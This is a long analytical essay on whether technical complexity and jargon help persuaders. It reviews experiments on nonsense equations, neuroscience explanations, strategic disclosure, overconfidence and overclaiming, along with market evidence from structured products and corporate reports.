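Technical material can also be irrelevant to the argument it accompanies. Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012) describes an experiment in which 200 people with postgraduate degrees judged the quality of research from the abstracts of two published papers, one in anthropology and one in sociology. Eriksson had taken a sentence containing an equation from an unrelated paper and added it to one of the abstracts, where the equation made no sense. On the whole, participants rated the abstract with the equation higher.

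The effect appeared only among people without degrees in mathematics, science, technology or medicine, who presumably met equations less often in their own work. They could read the rest of the abstract but couldn't assess the equation, which seems to have worked as a source cue.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues had run a similar test with brain science in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008). Participants read about a psychological finding, for example that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. One explanation was that people have trouble taking another point of view. Another was circular, repeating the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some participants also saw a phrase that explained nothing, which said that brain scans had linked the effect to circuits in the frontal lobes.

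All three groups preferred the good explanations to the circular ones. But the 81 people without training in neuroscience and the 22 students taking a course in it found explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, and this raised their ratings of the circular explanations most. The 48 experts did not find explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that technical language can hide a bad step in an argument, because the circular explanations had a definite flaw that people mostly noticed when the brain was not mentioned.

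Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues repeated the test on 385 college students in 2015. Irrelevant neuroscience again made explanations seem better, though this time it helped both good and circular ones. Adding pictures of brain scans to the text did not increase the effect. The researchers also tried irrelevant material from other sciences, including prestigious ones, but it worked less well than neuroscience, so sounding technical was not enough. Students probably think the brain is the right place to look for explanations of behaviour, so a sentence about the brain looks like a reason. To get this effect, a persuader has to pick technical material that seems relevant to the claim.

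### When the sender chooses the complexity

In all these experiments, the researchers decided how hard the message would be, whereas outside the laboratory the sender usually decides and has reasons for the choice. Economists call complexity "strategic" when a sender chooses it to make unfavourable information harder to extract.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2018), in *Complex Disclosure*, used a game to study whether complexity makes a message more persuasive. A computer picks a secret number from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and shows it to the sender. The sender cannot lie about the number but chooses how long the report is. A report of length 1 states the number. A report of length 20 gives the receiver 20 whole numbers between −10 and 10, chosen by the computer, that add up to it. The receiver has 60 seconds to guess the secret number, without paper or a calculator. The receiver earns more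 the closer the guess is, while the sender earns more the higher the guess is, whatever the secret number.

Theory predicts that senders will use simple reports. Suppose that receivers can't make sense of long reports at all, and that every sender uses them. A sensible receiver would guess about 5.5, the average of 1 to 10. Anyone with a 6 or more would then do better to state the number plainly. Once they do, a long report can only mean 1 to 5, and receivers guess 3. Senders with a 4 or 5 then do better to state their numbers too, which leaves 1 to 3, and receivers guess 2. The sender with a 3 switches next, then the sender with a 2, until only a sender with a 1 still uses a long report. If this held everywhere, receivers could infer from a complex report that the sender had bad news. Economists worked out this "unravelling" around 1980 for sellers deciding whether to reveal the quality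 of their goods.

In the main version of the experiment, 294 people played 30 rounds each, switching between the two roles. The table gives results for some of the secret numbers.

| Secret number | Reports with 5 numbers or fewer | Reports with 15 numbers or more | Receivers' average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 72.8% | 2.18 |
| 3 | 19.0% | 61.6% | 3.40 |
| 5 | 34.4% | 39.0% | 5.17 |
| 8 | 71.0% | 14.1% | 7.72 |
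| 10 | 79.6% | 9.4% | 9.60 |

Senders mostly stated good news plainly but made bad news complicated to work out, which helped them because receivers guessed too high. When a report contained all 20 numbers, the secret number averaged 3.46 and the guesses averaged 4.11. Part of that gap comes from random guesses the computer entered when receivers ran out of time, but the gap is still about half a point without them.

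Some overestimates are unavoidable, since any wrong guess about a 1 is too high. To allow for this, Jin and colleagues modelled a receiver who makes ordinary arithmetic errors but knows how often they happen and that long reports usually mean low numbers. For secret numbers from 4 to 7, that expectation would make the modelled receiver guess 0.18 too low on average, whereas real receivers guessed 0.10 too high.

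### Naive or overconfident

Naivety about why senders use long reports seems an unlikely explanation. After the last round, subjects estimated the average secret number behind the longest reports, those with 16 to 20 numbers. Only 12.6% put it above the true average for their session. Most people were too suspicious, with estimates averaging 2.5 when the true figure was 3.6. Yet during the game, the same people had guessed an average of 4.2 when they saw such reports.

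Jin and colleagues think overconfidence explains much of this. They asked 160 of the subjects to add up four sets of 20 numbers, and 33.8% overestimated how many sums they had got right.

Suppose that a receiver adds up a long report and gets 7. In the experiment, only about 5% of reports with at least 15 numbers concealed a 7, and more than half concealed a 3 or less. On the test, people who finished a sum in time got it right about 72.5% of the time. If a wrong answer were equally likely to be any of the other nine numbers, the chance that the secret number really is 7 would be

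(0.05 × 0.725) / (0.05 × 0.725 + 0.95 × 0.275 / 9) ≈ 0.56

A naive receiver, who thinks all ten numbers are equally likely, would say 0.725. A receiver who never doubts their own addition would say 1, however suspicious long reports are. So someone can know that senders hide bad news in long reports and still be misled by one.

Adding the measured overconfidence to the model brought its predictions close to the real guesses, while adding naivety alone improved them only a little. People who were more overconfident or more naive tended to make larger errors. They guessed about a quarter of a point higher on long reports for each test question by which they overestimated their score. The exact split between the two causes is uncertain because the model is simple and an arithmetic test may not capture how confident people feel about their addition during a game.

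Practice did not end the effect. After every round, both players saw the secret number, the length of the report and the guess. Receivers' average error on long reports fell from 1.27 in the first ten rounds to 1.00 in the last ten. But senders also learned, and as the game went on, those with a 10 used shorter reports and those with a 1 used longer ones. In an earlier game by the same researchers, senders could only reveal the number or say nothing, and repeated feedback pushed people towards the theoretical result. Unlike silence, a long report gives receivers a sum to do, and they can be overconfident in an answer that feels like their own.

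Adding numbers is very different from following an argument, and Jin and colleagues leave open whether overconfidence matters as much when the difficulty is in the language. The students who overlooked contradictions in short texts still felt they had understood them, which suggests that overconfidence could matter more with language, since people adding numbers at least know they might have made a mistake.

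### Whom the listener blames

When a message is hard to follow, how listeners judge the speaker seems to depend on what they think made it hard. In a pilot study, Ratneshwar and Chaiken found that people blamed incomprehensible messages on the source and thought less of them. Oppenheimer got the opposite result with an application essay printed on a printer that was running out of toner, which left the text faint and streaky. Readers rated the author's intelligence at 5.0, compared with 4.0 for a clean copy. They could see that the printer was at fault and apparently overcorrected for it. Only 27 students took part, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. When Oppenheimer used an awkward typeface, a less obvious cause of difficulty, the author's rating dropped slightly.

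A speaker who is hard to follow benefits when listeners blame the difficulty on the subject or their own ignorance. Credentials probably make this more likely. A juror who can't follow a famous biochemist can conclude that biochemistry is hard, but may hear the same words from an obscure one as bluster. Philosophers and psychologists call a related idea the guru effect. According to *Persuasion and Pragmatics*, people who trust a source interpret its unclear statements differently, and this can change their attitudes. If they assume that a guru must mean something profound, they may come up with a profound meaning themselves.

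This would explain the PCB trial fairly well but the Descartes result badly, perhaps because the students had a passage they could understand and so didn't need to supply anything.

Whether complexity helps a persuader depends as much on their evidence as on their reputation. In the game, senders with a 10 usually did worse by using a long report, because receivers shown a plain 10 nearly always guessed right. A persuader with a strong case and modest credentials has the least to gain from complexity, while one with a weak case and a distinguished name has an incentive to use it. In the PCB trial, a scientist of the first kind persuaded ten of twelve jurors with plain language and ten of sixteen with technical language, though numbers that small can't prove much.

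Jurors had to reach a verdict and receivers had to enter a guess, so neither could respond to a confusing message by walking away. A customer who can't follow a salesman can leave without buying. Complexity could therefore hurt a persuader more in a shop than it did in the laboratory, unless the customer has to buy soon, as when they need a mortgage by a deadline.

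## Comparisons of people: are abstract reasoners easier to mislead?

We use "abstract reasoners" to mean people who are practised at following an argument by its form, without relying on familiar content, and who tend to accept its conclusion. No single test identifies them, so the evidence comes from people who partly resemble them, such as those who do well on reasoning puzzles, are good with numbers or have technical degrees.

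Abstract reasoners could be easier to mislead for any of three reasons. They might miss more unwarranted leaps in an argument than other people do, overrate their ability to catch those leaps, or act on conclusions that other people would say they accept but then ignore.

Someone who is better than average at spotting bad arguments can still be harmed more by them, if they are more likely to act on the ones they accept. Suppose Ann and Ben each hear 100 unsound arguments, each for doing something harmful. If Ann accepts 40 and acts on 2 of those, while Ben accepts 10 and acts on 5, Ben makes more harmful mistakes even though he rejects more of the arguments.

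### Protection from not acting on arguments

Scott Alexander worries about people like Ben. His Slate Star Codex essay on being persuaded by pseudohistory begins with a friend's complaint that most people lack the skill of believing arguments, meaning that they don't accept a conclusion even after someone has proved it to them. Alexander agreed at first, but a few hours later he decided that teaching people this skill would be a terrible idea. He thinks he could out-argue the average uneducated person on most topics, and so could a politician, a crooked businessman or a smooth-talking boyfriend. People who accepted every argument they couldn't answer would be at the mercy of anyone cleverer than they were. They protect themselves by refusing to believe anything that sounds weird. (In some circles, "astrology doesn't work" sounds weird.)

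The people Alexander knows who act most readily on ideas are also the cleverest. He suggests that this is because only very clever people can live this way without immediate disaster, rather than because it takes a clever person to overcome the natural reluctance to act on ideas. In his view, everyone else has lost too many arguments to still trust arguments. A brilliant engineer may never have met anyone who could talk him into something false, so if he hears a good argument for terrorism, he has no habit of ignoring it.

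In this account, having been fooled before protects people from being misled. Able people can have that experience too, so the account puts fewer people at risk than it seems to. Alexander himself has been fooled, at least about ancient history.

Phil Goetz (2009), in *Reason as memetic immune disorder*, makes a similar argument about whole cultures. He thinks every culture carries some dangerous ideas, along with habits that keep people from acting on them. People who grow up in a religion learn which commandments they can ignore. Adult converts haven't learned this, and Goetz remembers missionaries' stories of new Christians who read the Bible and made everyone in the village confess all their sins against one another. He fears that reasoning can have the same effect as conversion, because it removes these protective habits and leaves the dangerous ideas in place. A later post, *Buckets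 and memetic immune disorders*, expresses this in logical terms. Someone who believes P and works out that P implies Q must also believe Q, however bad P was to begin with.

But they could also give up P. If Q is monstrous, that is a good reason to doubt whatever implies it, and a practised reasoner should know this better than most people. One reply to Goetz points out that converts are a poor comparison, because changing religion as an adult already takes some zeal.

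In one of Goetz's own examples, the blind spot caused harm. Americans professed that all people were equal but for generations failed to notice that this was a reason to free slaves or let women vote. Alexander likewise admits that only people who lack his protection can discover that a belief everybody holds is wrong. Acting on arguments is harmful only when too many of them are unsound.

A law student who commented on Alexander's essay gave an example in which the clever arguments were the bad ones. In *Buck v. Bell* the US Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation, with celebrated judges such as Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis in the majority. The only dissenter was Pierce Butler, a Catholic whom the student considers wrong about nearly everything else. Butler gave no reasons, and the student allows that he may just have been lucky. Such cases are also easy to find by looking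 back for someone who happened to be right.

Even very clever people seem to keep most of this protection. Alexander has never heard a coherent refutation of the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation, but he has never met anyone who lives as though it were true. He has heard of one man who became a religious fundamentalist because of Pascal's Wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet. Doctors are well trained to follow technical arguments, but he thinks responsible ones ignore most exciting new studies until others have repeated and reviewed them.

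### Why ability might protect people

One reader of the 2020 essay on incomprehensible speakers expected more able people to be harder to mislead. The reader argued that as people become more intelligent and learn more, they can follow more of the work that is honest, so a larger share of what they can't follow is nonsense. They needn't be the best in their field, because people can usually understand arguments somewhat more advanced than any they could produce.

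Suppose 10 of 100 lectures are nonsense that nobody can follow. A novice also gets lost in 45 of the 90 sound lectures, so a lecture that loses the novice has an 18% chance (10 in 55) of being nonsense. An expert gets lost in only 5 of the sound ones, which makes the chance 67% (10 in 15). The novice should usually blame their own ignorance, while the expert has good reason to suspect the lecturer. The same reader thought programmers would be especially hard to bluff, because incomprehensible things in software are usually just wrong.

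This is a good argument about people who notice they are overloaded, but it doesn't help a listener who never feels lost. Another reader once had to study psychoanalytic theories that seemed empty to him after he had stared at them for several minutes. He wondered whether the bluff works best with arguments that people don't notice they have failed to understand. Able people may also face harder arguments. A listener who can follow thirty steps may sit through forty, whereas someone who can follow five gives up at ten without being persuaded.

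### Reflective people and impressive nonsense

In *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit*, Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues (2015) asked people to rate how profound sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" were. Websites had generated the sentences by putting randomly chosen buzzwords in grammatical order. In the first of four studies, 279 Canadian students rated them 2.6 on average on a scale from 1 to 5, between "somewhat profound" and "fairly profound".

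All four studies included a test of reasoning problems with tempting wrong answers, such as the belief that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. The last two studies also included real motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain". The table shows how scores on the reasoning test correlated with the ratings. The last column uses the rating of the real quotations minus the rating of the nonsense.

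| Study | People | Rating of nonsense | Rating of real quotations | Difference between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 | −0.28 | – | – |
| 2 | 187 | −0.34 | – | – |
| 3 | 114 | −0.33 | −0.12 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 232 | −0.21 | −0.14 | 0.10 |

People who reasoned better were less impressed by nonsense. The correlation was −0.33, so if we picked two people at random, the better reasoner would give the nonsense the lower rating about 61% of the time.

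The last column, which shows how well people tell nonsense from real quotations, matters more because someone who is unimpressed by everything will also rate nonsense low. The evidence there is weaker. The largest study that measured it found a correlation of 0.10, which could easily be due to chance, and pooling the two studies gives about 0.14. At that correlation, if two people were picked at random, the better reasoner would be better at telling nonsense from real quotations about 55% of the time. Reflective people seem to be partly better judges and partly harder to impress. Similarly, an unbelievable conclusion mostly makes people harder to convince without helping them find the flaw.

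Enjoying reasoning may protect people less than being good at it. In the second study, people's scores on a questionnaire about how much they liked and trusted careful reasoning correlated only weakly with their ratings of nonsense (−0.13, not statistically significant). Abstract reasoners are defined partly by liking and trusting careful reasoning, so their puzzle scores may overstate how well protected they are.

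These sentences also contain no steps. Someone who laughs at "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena" could still miss a quantifier shift.

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one believes its conclusion, is closer to the problem of checking arguments. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) gave 404 Canadian and American adults ten reasoning puzzles and six tasks that each tempt people into a particular bias. Those who did better on the puzzles showed less belief bias. They were also less likely to judge a decision by its outcome and less influenced by an irrelevant number when estimating. On the other three tasks, ability made no clear difference.

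So people who reason well seem to miss fewer unsupported steps in short arguments. We have no evidence that this reverses with longer arguments, but none of these experiments tested any.

### Numeracy and political loyalty

Skill might be less help when people want a particular answer. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), with 1,111 American adults. Some of them saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

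| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash got worse for 25% of the people who used the cream and only 16% of those who didn't, but the cream can seem to work because 223 is the biggest number. As one would expect, people who were good with numbers got this right more often.

Other participants saw the same figures presented as data on whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduced crime. For some of them the correct answer was that the ban worked, and for others that it didn't. People were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, by about 25 percentage points among the less numerate and about 45 among the more numerate.

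Kahan and colleagues think numerate people check the arithmetic mainly when they dislike the obvious answer. When they like it, they accept it without checking, as anyone else would. If this is right, a persuader could exploit it, because skilled people may not use their skill on an argument they already want to accept.

The gap can widen without numerate people making more mistakes, because skill can help a lot with welcome answers and only a little with unwelcome ones. A preregistered replication by Persson and colleagues (2021) did not confirm that the political slant grows with numeracy. Stanovich (2013) reports that myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own side when weighing evidence, has very little relation to intelligence across many kinds of experiment. Clever people are probably about as partisan as everyone else.

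### Seeing bias in other people

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich (2012) found that it was slightly larger in people with higher test scores and more reflective habits. *The New Yorker* covered the study under the headline "Why smart people are stupid". A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* pointed out that the study found that being smart doesn't make the blind spot smaller, not that smart people are more biased.

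Another team, Scopelliti and colleagues (2015), found no link between the blind spot and verbal test scores, and a small link in the opposite direction for mathematics. Both teams relied on self-reported scores, so Mandel and colleagues tested ability directly. Participants read descriptions of biases and rated from 1 to 7 how much they and the average respondent showed each one. The gap between the two ratings correlated with ability at 0.20, both in an experiment with 653 people and in the one with 404.

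That is ambiguous evidence that able people overrate themselves. In the larger experiment, abler people rated themselves as less biased. In the smaller one, their self-ratings were about the same as everybody else's, but they rated other people as more biased. They actually were less biased on three of the six tasks, so the gap between their ratings of themselves and of others could be partly accurate.

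People's ratings of themselves as less biased than others can't all be accurate, because those who claimed to be less prone to a particular bias did no better on the task that measured it. The only exception was the halo effect, in which one good quality affects how people judge other qualities. Mandel and colleagues think the wording of the questions explains much of this blind spot. Participants read that people in general have these biases, so they naturally rate the average respondent as highly biased, but they read nothing about how biased they are themselves.

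### Experts and invented terms

Someone who claims to recognise a term that doesn't exist has certainly overrated their knowledge. *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015) used made-up terms to study people who consider themselves experts. The Association for Psychological Science describes the experiments in *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*. In one, 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three made-up ones such as "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the made-up terms, whatever their actual knowledge. In another experiment, 49 participants were warned that some terms would be fake, and the pattern remained.

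The researchers tested whether feeling like an expert causes these claims by giving some people an easy quiz about famous American places. The quiz made them think they knew more about geography, and they then claimed more knowledge of places that don't exist than people who took a hard quiz or no quiz.

This study was about people who felt like experts, so it does not show that actual experts are especially prone to overclaiming. *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2024) combined 17 studies and found that people who actually knew more claimed less false knowledge. OBHDP (2024), the newsletter of the journal that published the paper, calls this protection modest. The protection was stronger among people who thought of themselves as experts.

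People who have just started learning a subject may be the easiest to mislead. In *Learning More Than You Can Know*, Atir and Dunning (2025) found that students who had taken an introductory finance class claimed to know more made-up financial terms than students who had taken a different class. A class in psychology and law had a similar effect. Presumably the students' sense of expertise grew faster than their knowledge. Beginners may therefore be more at risk than people who have read nothing on the subject, who at least know to ask what the terms mean.

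*Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* (Han and Dunning, 2024) compared experts and non-experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. Experts were less overconfident overall, but they were at least as confident as non-experts in the answers they got wrong. According to *the overconfidence game*, an article by the John Templeton Foundation, which funded the study, experts were less overconfident simply because they got more answers right.

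For example, suppose an expert answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a novice answers 50, and both say they are 85% sure of every answer. The expert is overconfident by 5 points and the novice by 35, but neither can tell which of their answers are wrong.

If checking arguments works the same way, experts will miss fewer leaps than novices but get no more warning when they miss one. This unnoticed overload would be especially awkward for people whom others rely on to notice mistakes. However, participants in the studies answered questions about facts and terms and did not have to judge a chain of reasoning.

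### Who loses money to investment fraud

The *Investor Fraud Study* (2006), commissioned by the investor education foundation of the US brokers' regulator NASD, found that victims of investment fraud scored higher than non-victims on financial literacy questions. The victims were also more likely to listen to sales pitches and to rely on their own knowledge when choosing investments.

This result has several possible explanations besides the common one, that knowing about finance makes people easier to defraud. Fraudsters look for people with savings, who tend to know more about finance. People who already invest also receive more offers and have more reason to listen to them. Some victims may have learned about finance only after they were cheated.

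These differences can hide a large protective effect. Suppose there are 1,000 people who know a lot about finance and 1,000 who know little. Fraudsters pitch to 400 of the knowledgeable people, and 10% of those 400 invest. They pitch to 100 of the others, and 20% of those 100 invest. That makes 40 knowledgeable victims and 20 less knowledgeable ones. Two-thirds of the victims know a lot about finance, even though a knowledgeable person who hears the pitch is half as likely to fall for it.

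Later surveys fit this explanation fairly well. A 2011 national survey of fraud victims by AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that victims of investment fraud tended to be men with more education and higher incomes, as one would expect if fraudsters target people with money. *Financial literacy and fraud detection* (Engels, Kumar and Philip, 2020) found that financial knowledge helped people detect fraud, though not much. A person one standard deviation above the average in knowledge was about three percentage points more likely to detect it.

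The victims' reliance on their own knowledge is still worrying, because a fraudster can flatter people who think they can judge an investment for themselves. But the survey can't show whether victims overestimated their ability to do this more often than other investors did.

### Engineers among violent extremists

Goetz suspects that Western education contributes to radical Islam by teaching people to look for logical consistency, which they then apply to the Koran. He cites a 2005 newspaper article by Peter Bergen and Swati Pandey about 75 Muslim terrorists. By his account, over half had attended a Western college and only 9% had attended a madrassa, or religious school. Even if those figures are right, they cover only terrorists, not the many Muslims who study in Europe and go home to ordinary jobs.

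The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog studied the question much more thoroughly in *Engineers of Jihad* (2016). They collected biographies of 497 members of violent Islamist groups and could find the university subject of 207. Of those, 93 (45%) had studied engineering, far above engineering's share of students in the members' home countries.

Alexander's explanation is that able engineers have never learned to distrust a good argument. He also mentions the rival explanation that engineering teaches people to see the world in terms of right and wrong answers, which suits fundamentalism. Gambetta and Hertog doubted that the pattern arises because groups recruit engineers for their technical skills. They put more weight on disappointed ambition, since many Middle Eastern countries trained engineers for careers that their economies then failed to provide.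 In Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find work, they were not overrepresented among the extremists.

Disappointment can't explain why engineers also turn up unusually often among extremists in richer countries. Gambetta and Hertog therefore suggest that personality plays a part, and that some people who choose engineering dislike ambiguity and want a well-ordered society. Engineers are also overrepresented on the violent far right but rare on the violent far left, where students of the humanities and social sciences are more common.

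That last finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that abstract reasoners follow arguments too far. Left-wing revolutionaries wrote a great deal of dense theory, so if a weakness for long arguments drew engineers to extremism, Marxist groups should have attracted many of them. The finding fits better with the idea that engineers prefer certain kinds of conclusions.

Extremists may not have come to their views through reasoning, either. Marc Sageman's *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) found that most of the jihadists he studied had joined through friends or relatives. Someone who joins that way may learn the arguments afterwards. Hardly any engineers become terrorists, so even if Alexander were right about those who do, we could infer very little about the average engineer from the statistics.

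### What a direct test would need

No published study appears to have tested all three claims on the same people. Only the claim that abstract reasoners overrate themselves has any direct support, from experts' confidence in their wrong answers and, less clearly, from the blind-spot studies. The evidence on whether able people miss more logical leaps mostly suggests that they miss fewer. Alexander and Goetz offer a plausible mechanism and some anecdotes for the claim that abstract reasoners are more likely to act on conclusions, but the figures on fraud victims and engineers have too many other possible explanations to show whether it is true.

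A proper test could first measure separately how well participants reason and how readily they act on an argument they can't rebut. Participants would then read arguments of five, ten and twenty steps about subjects on which they had no opinion. Half the arguments would contain a known gap in the reasoning. After each one, participants would say whether the conclusion followed and how sure they were, then decide how much of their payment to bet on it.

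If Alexander is right, the better reasoners should catch more leaps but bet more on each argument whose leap they miss. The experiment should mainly measure whether they lose more money overall, and whether that changes as the arguments get longer. Before the betting began, the experimenters could also show some of the good reasoners a few leaps they had missed. On Alexander's account, those people should become more cautious, because they would have had the experience that taught everyone else to be careful.

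## Records from markets, universities and close-knit groups

In 2007 the French bank Crédit Agricole sold savers an eight-year investment called Jayanne 4, which took in more than two billion euros. At the end, savers would get back their money plus the larger of two sums. One was 5% for each of the first three years, plus 5% for each later year in which the worst performer of four stock indices was at or above its starting level. The other was the average gain of the four indices across readings taken every six months, capped at 100%.

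The condition about the worst performer is easy to underrate. If each of the four indices has a 60% chance of being at or above its starting level, the chance that all four are is 60% if they always move together, but only 13% if they move independently. Jayanne 4 matured in 2015 and paid 116% of the original investment, which was one percentage point above the guaranteed minimum and a return of less than 2% a year.

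Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, use Jayanne 4 to introduce a study of 53,541 such products, which banks sold to households in 16 European countries from 2002 to 2010. Records like these can help to show whether real sellers profit from complexity, a question the theorem about hidden bad loans left open.

Their software analyzed a standard description of each product. It counted the features in the payment formula (such as a cap on gains) and the scenarios, which it identified by words like "if" and "otherwise", and it measured the length of the text. The average product had 2.5 features and the most complex had seven. Complexity rose by more than 15% over the period.

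Extra conditions let a bank advertise a higher return. A bank that can afford to pay 4% for certain can offer 8% if it pays only when a coin lands heads, or 16% if it pays only after two heads. The advertised best case averaged 8.2% a year, while a standard market interest rate averaged 3.7%.

| Outcome | Change with each extra feature, per year | Products compared |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised best-case return | +0.29 percentage points | 26,352 |
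| Bank's hidden margin | +0.34 points | 141 |
| Return actually paid | −0.40 points | 5,282 |

(The paper's text gives 0.58 for the last figure.) The hidden margin is the difference between the product's price and what it would cost the bank to cover its promise. The banks' disclosed fees did not rise with complexity, so buyers of complex products paid more through the hidden margin, where they were least likely to notice. The journal version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (Celerier and Vallee, 2017), also reports that more complex products advertised higher returns, carried more risk and appeared to earn banks more.

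A more innocent explanation is that complex products give households a mix of risk and return they couldn't easily get otherwise. Célérier and Vallée doubt this, partly because complexity increased when interest rates were low and savers were looking for better returns. They also note that savings banks, whose customers mostly have low or middle incomes, sold products that were more complex than those of commercial banks. But private banks, which serve the wealthy, also sold products with more features than commercial banks did, by almost as wide a margin.

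The margins are the best evidence that complexity cost buyers money, though they come from only 141 products tied to a single stock index. The returns are harder to interpret because the period included a financial crisis and some products did badly by chance.

This evidence doesn't show that buyers tried to follow the formula and made a mistake. Many may never have read it. Complexity may have worked mainly by letting salespeople quote a higher return. Banks gave these products names like Elixir and Conquistador, and one put its 6.2% best-case return in the name.

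### Experienced buyers in Brazil

*Product Complexity, Investor Experience, and Returns* (De Genaro, Liberti and colleagues, 2024), a study of Brazil's market, has better information about the buyers. It uses regulators' data on 43,223 products and 150,942 investors from 2016 to 2019. Complex and simple products earned similar returns overall, but when the researchers controlled for the issuer, seller, underlying asset and month of sale, complex products earned about 3.5 percentage points less than simple ones.

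The loss fell mainly on people who had never traded shares or derivatives. In a simpler comparison, these buyers earned 2.6 points a year less on complex products than on simple ones. Experienced buyers earned about three points a year more on complex products, so the gap between complex and simple products differed by 5.86 points between the two groups.

Experienced buyers were less likely to have a university degree, which is evidence against using education to measure how well people handle complicated offers. Experienced buyers also bought more often through independent brokers, who sell products from several banks and can turn down the bad ones. Part of their advantage may therefore have come from choosing a good broker to check the products, rather than from working through the formulas themselves.

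### Company reports that are hard to read

Managers with disappointing results have an obvious reason to write about them obscurely. The accounting researcher Feng Li (2006), in *Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence*, tested whether they do, using 55,719 annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2004. He measured their length and their score on the Fog Index, a formula that is supposed to give the years of schooling a reader needs:

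Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The median score for annual reports was 19.2, which is the score of a text with 24-word sentences in which 24% of the words are long. Editorials in *The Wall Street Journal* averaged 15.2.

Companies that made a loss did write foggier reports, but only by 0.16 points, the same effect as lengthening the average sentence by less than half a word. Scores typically varied by about 1.4 points, and a company that lost money was only about 1.1 times as likely as a profitable one to write a report that much foggier than average. The accounts state the loss, so an investor would learn far more from them.

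Managers have more to gain from hiding what the accounts don't show, such as whether this year's profit will last, and the pattern was stronger there. Among profitable companies, about five cents less of each extra dollar of profit recurred the next year when the annual report was fairly hard to read (75th percentile of difficulty) than when it was fairly readable (25th percentile). The journal version, Li (2008), keeps both findings.

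Temporary profits may simply take more explaining. Li tried to test this by looking at executives with many unexercised stock options, who gain more from a high share price. The link between hard-to-read reports and short-lived profits was stronger at their companies, which supports the idea that managers were hiding something. But hard-to-read reports did not predict poor share returns over the following four years, so investors as a whole don't seem to have been fooled.

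The measure is also crude. *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* finds the Fog Index poorly suited to financial documents. The index counts even "company" and "operations" as hard words. Siano and Wysocki find that the amount of numbers in a text largely explains earlier results linking readability to economic outcomes.

### Complexity that informs

Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018), in *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, tried to separate complexity that informs investors from complexity that hides information. They studied conference calls in which managers present quarterly results and answer financial analysts' questions. Arnold's (2018) summary for investment professionals, also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, gives the sample as 60,172 calls between 2002 and 2011.

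The method compares managers' language with that of the analysts who question them, because analysts have little reason to confuse anyone. If both speak in complicated sentences, the business is probably complicated, but if only the manager does, the extra complexity looks more like concealment.

The gap between what managers and investors knew appeared to be smaller where the informative kind of complexity was higher, and larger where the concealing kind was higher. The researchers judged this gap by how easily the shares traded, since people are reluctant to trade with someone who may know more than they do. Arnold reports that concealment made shares up to 12% harder to trade at the median. He also notes that when struggling companies spoke in complicated language, some of it was informative. However, analysts may copy a manager's jargon, in which case the method would count some concealment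 as information.

Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, found that during earnings calls investors correctly took complex language used to conceal information as bad news. But they were slow to react to informative complexity, which tended to precede growth in earnings. This delay disappeared when professional investors asked questions on the call. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) found that precise technical language helps specialists exchange information with each other.

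A company with excellent news may also have a lot of detail to explain. Aghamolla and Smith (2022), in *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, sorted companies' quarterly results from 1994 to 2019 by how the share price reacted. The reports were most complex when the news was very good or very bad, and simplest when it was in between. The differences were again small, but they suggest that a reader who treats complexity as a warning will sometimes reject the best companies.

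### Why an honest seller might choose complexity

Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco (2023), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Complex*, show that complex products aren't necessarily bad, even when sellers choose complexity out of self-interest and buyers are fully rational. Buyers in their model can misread even a simple offer, whereas nobody could misread a plain report in the laboratory disclosure game.

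Suppose a buyer will accept any product that is more likely to be good than bad. Inspecting a simple product gives the right verdict 80% of the time, while inspecting a complex one gives no information about its quality.

| Buyer's belief before inspecting | Product | Chance of a sale if simple | Chance of a sale if complex |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% likely to be good | Good | 80% | 100% |
| 70% likely to be good | Bad | 20% | 100% |
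| 30% likely to be good | Good | 80% | 0% |
| 30% likely to be good | Bad | 20% | 0% |

A seller whom the buyer already trusts does better with a complex product, whatever its quality, because inspecting it could only put the buyer off. A distrusted seller does better with a simple product. If that product is bad, the seller hopes the buyer will misjudge it.

In the full model, sellers also choose the quality of their products, and buyers' beliefs have to match what sellers do. Products become more complex and better when sellers' interests move closer to buyers', but more complex and worse when buyers need the product more or sellers face less competition. Asriyan and colleagues suggest that European savers' growing demand for safe investments, together with growing trust in advisers, could have produced the pattern that Célérier and Vallée found, even if the savers were not naive.

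The model doesn't prove that this happened, but it implies that nobody can judge a product's quality by its complexity without knowing why the seller made it complex.

### Papers that should not have passed

In 1996 the physicist Alan Sokal published an article in *Social Text*, a journal of cultural studies, arguing that modern physics supported fashionable ideas in philosophy and politics. He then revealed that it was a parody. One of its absurd claims was that people once thought π was constant and universal but now saw it as a product of history.

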